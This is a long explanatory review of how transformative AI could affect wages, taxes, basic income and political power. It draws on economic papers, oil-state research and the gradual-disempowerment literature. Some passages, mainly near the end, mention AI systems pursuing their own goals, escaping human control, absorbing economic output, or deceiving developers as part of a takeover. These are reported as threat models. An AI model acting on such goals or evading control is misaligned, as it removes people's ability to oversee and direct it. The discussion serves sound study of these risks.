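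Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calibrated a model to US history and used it to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. An unusual weakness of the historical part is that Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

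In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, from the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger agrees that bottlenecks will remain after 2030 but doubts that many of them will be human labour.

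That last point matters more for wages than the growth rate does. A shortage of electricity or building permits could slow growth as much as a shortage of skilled people, but the extra income would go to whoever owned the power stations or the permitted sites. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth, but bottlenecks would protect the labour share only if people were still doing the tasks that limit growth.

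### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, quantifies such disagreements for the next few years but gives no probabilities. The table compares the US economy at the start of 2030 with what it would have been without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI performs or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
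| GDP | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in office and professional jobs | 0.4% higher | 0.3% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Pay in other jobs | 1.1% higher | 5.9% higher | 33.6% higher |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Office and professional workers lose 31% of their total pay, while electricians, builders and others whom AI can't replace gain about the same amount. The country could afford to compensate the losers, since the gain in GDP is almost three times their loss. Compensating them would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

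Compensating displaced workers is harder to afford when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. If a company replaces work that cost $100 with AI that costs $95, workers lose $100 in wages and the company saves $5. In a variation of the substantial scenario with more automation and little new capital, compensating office and professional workers would use up 84% of the gain in GDP.

The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the small effects measured so far are consistent with all three. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

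Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use a different model, in which people build the AI, and find a similar split among workers. Pay falls for people AI can replace, such as customer-service staff, and keeps pace with GDP for doctors and teachers. It rises faster than GDP for the engineers who build AI, but only because the model assumes AI can't do their jobs. If a single company controlled AI, it would charge more and sell less. Fewer workers would be displaced, but there would be less income to share.

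### Robots and other new machines

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. The large pay rises for manual workers in their extreme scenario depend on this omission. Growiec and colleagues also expect that a shortage of robots could help manual workers for a time, since physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. If factories could soon build capable robots in large numbers, as the Plan A scenario assumes, electricians would face the same competition from automation as programmers.

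But the ability to build machines quickly can also raise wages. In the extreme scenario, average pay is 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. It would be 30% higher if investors could add any amount of capital without its cost rising, and 9% lower if capital were added much more slowly. People benefit from plentiful equipment as long as some work still needs them, but once robots can do that work too, each additional robot competes with them.

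### Demand for human work

Even if machines could do every job, customers might pay extra for a human teacher or musician. Trammell and Patel accept that people might keep working, perhaps for very high absolute wages. They still expect labour's share of income to vanish, provided that most customers find the machine's version a reasonable substitute and don't shift their spending to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful.

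In the ten-person economy, a labour share of 12%, or total pay of about 35, would be enough to protect the nine. Most of that pay would have to come from the owner, who has most of the money and would need to spend about a seventh of it on human work. This is possible, since rich people already pay for live performances and personal staff. But the nine would then depend on one person's tastes, and would lose their pay if the owner preferred to invest in more robots.

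### Falling prices

AI would make many goods cheaper, but the ten-person figures already allow for the average fall in prices. The nine would keep their standard of living only if the things they buy became at least 28% cheaper compared with everything else. Suppose they spend half their income on housing. If their other purchases became 60% cheaper and housing stayed the same price, they would be slightly better off. But if housing also became 50% more expensive, they would be clearly worse off.

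Land is the main worry because, as Conversable Economist points out, AI can't make more of it. Trammell and Patel are less worried about the near future. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and they expect the very rich to compete for the most beautiful beaches, not for ordinary homes around Kansas City. They think land might become much more valuable later, if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world. People without capital would then have to outbid the factories' owners for somewhere to live.

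## Which taxes and payments would reach the gains

In the ten-person economy, AI triples output to 300 but leaves nine people poorer, because 285 goes to owners of capital and one person owns 90% of the capital. A 30% tax on all capital income could more than make up their loss. It would raise 85.5, which would give each person 8.55 if shared equally.

| | Before AI | After AI, no tax | After AI, with the tax and payment |
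|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's income | 42 | 258 | 189.6 |
| Each other person's income | 6.4 | 4.7 | 12.3 |

The owner still has more than four times as much as before AI, and the others have nearly twice as much. But these figures hold only if nobody avoids the tax or invests less because of it.

Real taxes differ in how easily people can avoid them and in whether what they tax grows or shrinks as AI takes over more work. This comparison relies mainly on the survey by Growiec and colleagues and on Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026).

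| Tax on | Who mainly pays | How people avoid it | Tax base if people still do some essential tasks | Tax base if AI can do them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Owners, and workers if investment leaves | Move profits or assets abroad, delay selling | Settles at a steady share of income | Approaches all income |
| Compute and robots | Owners and their customers | Build in another country | Grows with automation | A large part of all income |
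| AI use (tokens) | Buyers of AI services | Under-report tokens, run a private model | Grows, then shrinks as a share of income | Grows, then shrinks as a share of income |
| Land | Landowners | Undervalue the land | Small | Small at first, but may grow |
| Energy | Data centres and their customers | Save power, move | Small | Small at first, but may grow |
| Consumption | Everyone, in proportion to spending | Buy abroad or off the books | Most of people's income | Shrinks as a share if owners or AI systems reinvest most output |

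### Capital income and capital flight

A tax on profits, dividends, interest and capital gains would keep up with automation better than most other taxes. Trammell and Patel think that after full automation, a global, steeply progressive tax of this kind would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been.

The present US tax system would collect much less. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe a scenario in which AI makes the economy 35% larger after thirty years and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. They assume the government would collect only about 15% of that income, partly because owners can postpone tax on their gains and heirs can escape it. Federal debt would end up lower by 49% of GDP.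 If the extra income were taxed at the 25.9% average rate that the richest fifth now pays, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The Tax Policy Center concludes that taxing capital income better would probably do more than a new tax on AI alone.

A country that raises its tax rate alone may lose investment. Suppose investors can earn 7% after tax elsewhere. If the country taxes returns at 30%, a project there has to earn 10% before tax to match that, so investors will turn down projects that earn 8% or 9%. Workers then have less equipment and earn less, so they bear part of the cost. If every country charged 30%, investors couldn't avoid the tax by moving their money abroad, though they might still save less.

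Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting to make capital taxes ineffective unless countries cooperate, but they don't estimate how much capital would leave. Chips in a finished data centre are expensive to move, so the bigger risk is that companies build the next one elsewhere. One plan in their survey, by Garman, would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country, which would not change if the company moved abroad.

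A tax on exceptional profits need not discourage investment, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that such profits are hard to recognise. Suppose investors put 10 into each of ten AI start-ups, and nine fail while one pays back 150. The winner's profit is 140, but the ten investments together made only 50. A 90% tax on the winner's profit would take 126 and leave the investors with 24 of the 100 they put in, so they would not invest again.

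In Jackson and Kanik's model, the taxes needed to compensate displaced workers also change over time. If a single company controls AI, a tax on its profits can't at first cover what those workers lose. The government must also tax people whose pay AI has raised, such as the engineers who build it, until the company's profits grow enough to cover the full amount. In a competitive market, the tax rate on engineers rises and then falls if the aim is only to restore displaced workers' old standard of living, but it has to keep rising if they are to share equally in the gains.

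### Taxing the income or owning the assets

A public fund that owned 30% of all capital would receive 85.5 a year and pay each of the ten people 8.55, giving them the same incomes as the tax. The incomes match only if the fund gets the capital for free. If it borrowed to buy the capital at market value, most of the income might go to its lenders.

The incentive to invest depends on how the fund gets its share. If a new robot earns 10 a year, a 30% tax leaves its owner with 7. After a one-time transfer of existing capital to the fund, the owner would keep all 10, but as private owners added robots, the fund's share of the total would fall below 30%. The fund could maintain its share by reinvesting part of its income, which would leave less for payments. It could also take 30% of every new robot without paying for it, but the owner would then keep only 7, as under the tax.

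It is harder to keep income from a fund than from the tax office. If the owner hides 100 of capital income from the tax office, the tax raises only 55.5, and each of the nine ends up with 9.3 instead of 12.3. The fund would still receive 85.5, because a company can't pay dividends to one holder of ordinary shares and skip another. Dynan and colleagues make the same point about real companies, which avoid tax so that they can pay their shareholders more.

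The fund also has voting rights, whereas a tax leaves control with the private owners. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners who keep control would lobby for the public's payments to grow more slowly than capital income. Under universal basic capital, payments rise automatically with the income from the assets. But ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate their holdings.

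### Compute and robots

Growiec and colleagues favour taxes that reach compute and robots because these become the scarce resources once AI can do all essential work. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly wait until much later to tax them, because doing so means fewer machines and less output. Growiec and colleagues compare how much each policy reduces inequality and largely set aside its effect on investment, while Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that does the least damage to the economy. Someone who expects enormous growth anyway can worry less about that damage.

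A tax on machines that replace workers might still be useful early on if it changed what companies invent. Korinek and Stiglitz, in work that Korinek and Lockwood discuss, argue that it would encourage companies to develop machines that help workers instead. That reason for the tax disappears once human work has lost most of its value.

US proposals mostly target tax breaks. Senator Wyden's draft and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would stop companies from deducting the whole cost of a data centre's equipment at once, Thomson Reuters reports. Senator Sanders would end such deductions for equipment generally and add excise taxes on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation, which calls his approach punitive. On its own, ending the immediate deduction would cost a company only about $1.90 per $100 of chips. Deducting the full $100 at once saves $21 in tax straight away, while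 spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save $4.20 a year, worth about $19.10 today at 5% interest.

PYMNTS reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks correcting the tax code's bias towards machines could work better than a new tax on computing. A company stops paying payroll tax on workers when it replaces them with machines. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%, but workers could no longer say they had paid for their Social Security.

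### The token tax

AI companies already count tokens to bill for them, so a token tax looks easy to collect. Representative Greg Casar makes this point in The American Prospect, where he calls for a tax on AI to slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from August, would tax token use and create a Work Protection Administration. Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would willingly pay a 10% tax on its token use, according to Fortune (2026).

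Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a detailed case for studying a tax that would charge AI providers a percentage of what they bill for tokens, such as 10%. The tax would depend on where the customer is, so providers could not avoid it by running the model in a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies of their own would collect revenue too.

Providers could still cheat by underreporting tokens or hiding the ones a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect how the model produces its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't yet work reliably. A company that runs a free model on its own chips would escape all three, so they suggest an international register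 of advanced chips. Powerful governments could also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

The plan exempts business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, to avoid discouraging investment. But the exemption removes the effect Casar and Gates want most, which is to slow job losses. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no token tax, while a student who subscribed to a chatbot would. To slow job losses, the tax would have to cover businesses, which would raise the cost of everything they use AI to produce.

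Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax might at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI, but that its effect fades as software's share of income shrinks towards zero. If people spend 10% of their income on AI when output is 100 but only 1% when output is 300, a 10% tax raises 1 at first and 0.3 later, which is too little to replace wages.

Both findings could be right, because Irwin and colleagues make their case only for the transition, when people earn less from work but still account for most consumption. The tax could help pay for retraining or temporary support, but not for a permanent income. The fading may also be slower than in the model. Growiec and colleagues count only software as AI, whereas a real token bill also covers chips and electricity, which they expect to stay scarce.

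Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations because better software can produce the same text with half the calculations, which would halve the revenue from a tax on calculations. A fixed charge per token would avoid this. But their example is a tax set as a percentage of the price, and competition would probably lead companies to pass the savings on as lower prices, so revenue would still fall.

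### Land and energy

Landowners bear the cost of a land tax, and the economy loses nothing, because nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Patel. Even a 100% tax on that income would raise at most 15 of the 300 in the ten-person economy, or 1.5 per person. Assessors would also have to separate the value of the land from the value of the buildings on it. The tax would raise more if land became scarcer.

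Korinek and Lockwood add other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets. They warn that some resources only look fixed. For example, a heavy tax on known rare earth deposits would discourage companies from looking for more.

Energy is easy to tax because meters record electricity use, and a tax on polluting energy also reduces pollution. But companies could respond by building data centres abroad or by designing AI that uses less power, which would save energy but raise less tax revenue.

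### Consumption taxes for the transition

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes while AI is displacing workers but people still do most of the consuming. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.) They start by showing how little a tax on work could then raise:

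Most revenue from taxing work, as a share of output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but 5% when labour's share is 5%. In the ten-person economy, the maximum would fall from 46 to about 15, even though output triples.

A steady consumption tax reaches money from every source without reducing the return on saving. Suppose someone has $150 in the bank and shops add a 50% tax to every price. The money buys $100 of goods today. If it earns 10% over a year, the resulting $165 buys $110 of goods, so the saver can still buy 10% more by waiting. A 30% tax on capital income would cut that gain to 7%. The consumption tax in effect takes a third of the person's existing wealth once, so a sudden increase would hurt retired people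 living on savings.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current US tax revenue from consumption would require a high tax rate, about 37.5%. A rate that high would give people more reason to buy off the books or do things for themselves. If such problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital income as well. A consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have, but equal payments to everyone can more than offset this.

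In the ten-person economy, suppose the owner always spends 58 and reinvests the rest, while the nine spend everything. If the government takes 30% of all spending, it can pay everyone about 4.1. Each of the nine can then buy goods worth 6.1, up from 4.7 with no tax but only half of what the capital tax gives them. A higher rate would not close the gap, because people consume only 100 of the 300 before the tax, and dividing those goods equally would give them just 10 each. The other 200 goes into new machines, and a consumption tax collects nothing from it until someone spends the income from those machines.

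### When AI systems absorb the output

The gains from AI might never be spent on human consumption, in which case a consumption tax would not reach them. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems use most of the economy's resources for other purposes. The systems might pursue goals of their own, or a few human owners who already have everything they want might let them reinvest almost all the income. The government would then have to tax capital directly.

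They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever the government takes now can't grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4% of the whole capital stock. Suppose the AI's capital starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. The government takes 4.8 of the 120 in the first year, and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing. A government that took half each year would collect 60 in the first year, but the capital would shrink, and by the fifth year it would collect less than a government taking 4%. The 4% is not a firm recommendation, because with the same growth and a stronger preference for spreading consumption evenly over time, the best rate is about 11%.

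The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl thinks that taxing capital would be a smaller change in practice than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. He argues in his reply (Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*) that if people still control AI, the world will be so rich that losing some investment hardly matters. Most countries already tax capital. He suggests that this makes people more willing to accept the economic system, and that standard tax theory needs radical rethinking because it ignores that benefit. He also asks why an AI that people no longer control would let anyone tax it. The harvesting model therefore applies best where a few owners who reinvest their gains still obey the law, or where a government or charity runs AI for everyone and must decide how much to pay out.

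### What basic-income trials can show

A UBI of $15,000 a year would cost the United States more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest, according to Dynan and colleagues. The payment would also have to grow with the economy, because if it stayed fixed while incomes doubled, it would be worth half as much relative to those incomes.

Three well-known trials tested how regular cash affects work.

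| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 adults on low incomes, compared with 2,000 who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month for three years | One to two hours a week less |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change in employment |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years, kept if they found a job | About six more days of work in the second year |

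The researchers chose recipients at random, so the comparisons are mostly fair. The Finnish result is less certain because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people in the second year. Growiec and colleagues conclude that trials generally find that payments reduce work little and improve well-being somewhat. This suggests that modest payments during the transition would not make most people stop working.

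The trials are much weaker evidence about payments that replace wages. Recipients lived in economies with plenty of jobs and knew that the money would stop after two or three years, so giving up a career would have been risky. The trials were also too small to change rents, prices or employers' behaviour, and no one had to pay a large new tax to fund them. If hardly anyone could find work, a small drop in working hours would not matter. The important questions would be whether the payment was enough to live on and what life without jobs would be like. Weinzierl suspects that no one can find out the full effects of a large, permanent UBI without trying one.

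He would rather use the money to subsidise work, including tasks that pay nothing today but mean a lot to the people who do them. Korinek and Lockwood, drawing on Korinek's earlier research with Juelfs, would make payments conditional on work only if work benefits society, or benefits workers in ways they fail to foresee. Otherwise, they argue, people are better off choosing for themselves. Dynan and colleagues report a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 39% preferred a guaranteed public job and 31% preferred a UBI if machines did almost all paid work. They suggest public jobs caring for children and old people, because this work needs little equipment and many families can't afford to pay for it.

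## Whether payments would last, and whom they would reach

A government could end a basic income after introducing it. Some researchers doubt that payments that others control would last once people had no work to withhold and no wages to tax. People in countries without AI companies might never receive any payments.

### From oil wealth to an "intelligence curse"

The idea of an "intelligence curse" extends an argument about oil to AI. A government that lives on oil money can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone, so it has less reason to run good schools or listen to its people. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and they call the harm that this income does to politics and growth the "resource curse".

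Its supporters argue that governments and companies treat people well partly because they benefit financially. Educated workers earn more and pay more tax, and companies have to offer good wages to attract good staff. People can also threaten those in power by voting them out, striking or rebelling. If AI did the work, spending on schools would no longer raise tax revenue, and strikes would no longer do economic damage. Governments would then gain more by spending on data centres, and a country that spent heavily on its citizens might fall behind one that didn't. Demand for human work would not necessarily help, because even if parents may always want human teachers, somebody has to fund the school.

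AI could also be worse than oil in two ways. Income from AI may not run out as oil does, so governments would have less reason to develop other industries and the workers to run them. And AI could do the work of armies and ministries, which even the richest oil state needs people to staff.

Irwin and colleagues conclude from this argument that governments should pass a token tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. But they weaken their case by writing that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when Oman is one of the best examples of an oil state that spent its money on its people.

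### Gradual disempowerment as a safety problem

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from governments to the economy and culture. They say people keep these systems working for them explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems have never been able to run without people. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Automating a police force, for example, would remove the chance that officers refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it began.

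If AI replaced most workers and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Power would therefore shift from the people to the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The payments would solve the economic problem by making people rely more on politics, while AI would also be weakening their political influence.

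"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or a universal basic income, and elections continue, but AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. Economic growth might hide the change. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't meet their basic needs in an economy that looks rich. A cash payment would protect people from this only if it rose as fast as the price of necessities.

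Kulveit and colleagues count this as a safety problem because it could end the same way as a takeover by an AI system that deceives its developers, with humanity permanently unable to direct its future and perhaps unable to survive. Every AI system could do what its owner asked while competition pushed companies and governments to hand over one decision after another, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent this outcome. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess is that there is a 50% chance of human extinction through such a process, on top of other dangers from AI.

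Payments can help remedy the problem even though they are also part of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses could lead to a gradual loss of control, and includes meeting people's economic needs among the ways to manage that risk. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest taxing AI revenue, both to redistribute it and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets. But they expect such measures to delay the problem at best. Each measure would reduce profits, so companies would look for ways around it, and countries that adopted it alone would become less competitive.

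In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this scenario too fatalistic, because every feedback in it makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, possibly long before AI can do everything, since they will react to what they think is coming. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, but they give little evidence that this influence would overcome such resistance.

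### What happened in oil states

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no link between countries' growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. In some tests, resources seemed to help democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy changed around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of it per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold. They argue that a few foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, but that governments then took over the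 oil fields or renegotiated the contracts, which gave rulers the money to cut taxes and reward supporters.

If that explanation is right, the curse begins when the government gets the money. That is a problem for every plan to put AI wealth in public hands, whether through taxes or a fund. But leaving the wealth with the companies would be no better for people without wages, so the practical question is how to stop a government from misusing it.

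Andersen and Ross studied why dictatorships persist, not whether rich democracies would collapse. Strong institutions seem to limit the political harm from oil money. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with similar countries that had none. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. That is a small sample, but a study of Brazil with a stronger design points the same way. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examined about 950 municipalities that receive offshore oil money under a fixed formula, so local politicians can't influence the amount. The money helped incumbents win re-election particularly where institutions were weak, and there they hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

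Oil doesn't explain every failure either. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame Guyana's democratic troubles mainly on ethnic division and a winner-take-all electoral system, even though the country had recently become rich in oil and seemed likely to suffer the resource curse.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Bhavnani and colleagues cite the political scientist Terry Karl's explanation that Norway had capable institutions before it found oil and was already rich enough not to need the money badly. Other established democracies also have capable institutions, but they might badly need the money from AI, because their revenue from wages would be disappearing as it arrived. Norwegians, by contrast, still work and pay tax on their wages.

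Even dictatorships sometimes share resource income with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that oil rulers spend more on welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow them. Oil money lets them pay for both clinics and soldiers, whereas poorer rulers have to choose. In the fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that faced none. Separatist revolts had no such effect, probably because rulers can't buy off people who want their own country.

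This supports Jedlička's view that opposition can change the outcome. Eibl and Hertog also expect welfare to outlast the threat that produced it, because cutting it would give opponents a cause to rally around. That is a good reason to start payments early. But both effects depend on rulers fearing their people, and automated police and soldiers could remove that fear. Eibl and Hertog also note that rulers prefer handing out welfare to sharing power. The Omani case shows that people can be healthy, educated and supported for decades without gaining control over the government that supports them, which is close to the milder form of disempowerment.

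### Payments to people who don't work

Rich democracies' support for old and disabled people is the main counterexample, and Trammell and Ho explain how such support could continue without anyone's labour. Each rich person pays taxes because the others' taxes fund the inspectors and courts that would punish them for cheating. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but it could also break down if enough rich people agreed to change the terms.

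Today's workers also have a personal reason to back these payments, because they expect to grow old and know they could become disabled. Robot owners would have no similar reason to support people without robots, since few of them would expect to become poor. But pensioners are a minority of voters, while people living on AI payments could be nearly all of them, and no democratic party could easily campaign to abolish the income of 90% of the electorate. AI payments therefore look fairly safe as long as elections decide who governs, but much less safe if elections become a formality. There is no precedent for how elections would work in a state that needs almost nobody's work.

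### From charity to off switches

Trammell and Ho's ranking of proposals by control over capital also has charity at one extreme and machines that citizens can switch off at the other. The table follows their order and adds how each arrangement could fail.

| Arrangement | What people control | How the payments could still end |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nothing | Owners change their minds |
| UBI | Their votes for the politicians who tax the owners | Politicians cut the payments, or companies escape the tax |
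| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for the politicians who oversee the fund | Politicians divert the money |
| UBC | Their own shares, dividends and shareholder votes | The state seizes the shares, or the companies lose their value |
| UBC with off switches | Machines that they can stop | Someone disables the switches |

With charity, robot owners would all donate because each wanted to keep the others' cooperation. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. At the opposite extreme, every citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device that could redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then switch off machines instead of striking. If they owned 30% of a country's robots and the government stopped respecting their rights, they could halt a large part of production. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very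 dangerous if done badly. A hostile country might hack the switches, and a small group that owned the equipment for a city's water supply could hold everyone else to ransom. Trammell and Ho include the idea mainly to show what real control would look like.

The order is less clear to someone who fears the government more than the companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state more power over companies than a UBI does, but citizens still have to control the state. When oil states nationalised their industries, many rulers used the new national companies to reward supporters. UBC avoids this by giving shares directly to people. But shares are only legal rights, and a government that could ignore elections could ignore those rights too. Wealth can also stop giving its owners power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocrats owned most of what mattered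 before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Citizens who held shares in today's AI companies could lose power in the same way if new companies overtook those companies.

Even if control is worth having, the state does not have to provide it. Trammell and Ho compare the choice to giving poor people cash or food stamps. With a UBI, people could decide how much security they wanted, whether by buying bonds, voting shares or a small farm, or by trusting that the next payment would arrive. But buying security would be slow. Someone who saved a tenth of a $15,000 basic income each year at a 5% return would have about $50,000 after twenty years. That would yield $2,500 a year, only a sixth of the income they would lose if the government cancelled the payments.

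The main political reason for the state to give citizens control over production is that wide ownership might protect everyone. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' belief that widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns. If a few people could build armies of drones, each citizen's stake in production would help protect other citizens. But most people would ignore that benefit to others when deciding how much to save, so they would buy too little control. The state could also install off switches more cheaply and quickly than millions of small shareholders could demand them. However, a government would have to give its citizens the means to resist it, and it is most likely to do that while it still needs them.

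### Who counts as the public

Most of these plans would make payments only within one country. Senator Sanders's fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year, or about $350 billion in total. The same amount divided among everyone in the world would come to a little over $40 each, about two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

Some justifications for the payments also apply to people outside the United States. AI can replace a call-centre worker in Manila as easily as one in Ohio. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the industry depends on insecure data work, much of it in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich countries receive most of the value. Foreigners have as good a claim as Americans if the fund is payment for training data, which came from all over the world, but no claim if it is justified on the grounds that Congress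 represents American voters.

Growiec and colleagues say that the world would need a globally administered UBI if AI could do all work, but nobody has the authority to collect taxes for one. The Windfall Clause would send money abroad through voluntary contracts, and Plan A would have the United States pay foreigners a small fraction of what it pays its own citizens. In both cases, recipients abroad would depend on a foreign company or government that they can't vote out, so the doubts about whether payments would last are even stronger for them. The paying country could also threaten to withhold the money in a dispute.

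### What countries without AI companies can tax

In a country behind the technological frontier, the economy could grow while residents got poorer. Suppose residents earn all of the country's output of 100. AI then doubles output to 200, but only 20 goes to workers, and foreigners own 90% of the machines and software that earn the other 180. Foreign owners receive 162, and residents receive 38. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among residents may fall, because the richest owners live elsewhere. They add that it makes no difference to residents whether the rest of the income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that are no longer under anyone's control.

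A country can tax what the machines earn if they are located there. A 30% tax on all capital income would take 48.6 from the foreign owners and bring residents' total income to 86.6. Restoring that income to 100 would require a rate of about 38%, and owners might then build elsewhere. A land tax would avoid that risk but would probably raise much less. An energy tax works only where the machines run, so a country that bought all its AI from data centres abroad would get nothing.

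That country would have to tax sales. Suppose its 50 million people and their businesses buy $10 billion of AI services a year. A 10% token tax would raise up to $1 billion, or $20 per person. Residents would pay much of that, because providers could raise their prices to cover the tax. To collect from the foreign owners, the country would need a share of their profits. If it accounted for 1% of a company's worldwide sales, it could claim the right to tax 1% of the profits, wherever the company reported them. Garman's plan for a public fund uses a similar rule. A country with a large market could probably insist on such terms, but one with a small market would risk losing access to the best AI or facing tariffs from the company's home country.

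Governments could also buy shares in foreign AI companies now, much as Norway's fund invests around the world. If AI then took over most work, their citizens would gain even if their governments couldn't tax those companies. But the countries with the most to lose are the least able to afford the shares, and their ownership would be only as secure as foreigners' property rights in the United States or China.

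## Whether public ownership would make AI development safer

A public stake could make AI companies more careful, because their private owners would gain less from rushing and public directors could vote against a dangerous release. But the government might regulate the companies less carefully, because more of its income would depend on them. Senator Sanders's newspaper essay on public ownership said little about either effect, so ScienceMon (2026), in *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, raised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI safety debate ideas. One commenter, Michael Dickens, counted a weaker incentive to race among the benefits, but thought the plan had "basically nothing to do with" the risk of human extinction, whereas another, Matrice Jacobine, thought a public fund might lead companies to give AI's dangers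 more weight.

### The race to build AI first

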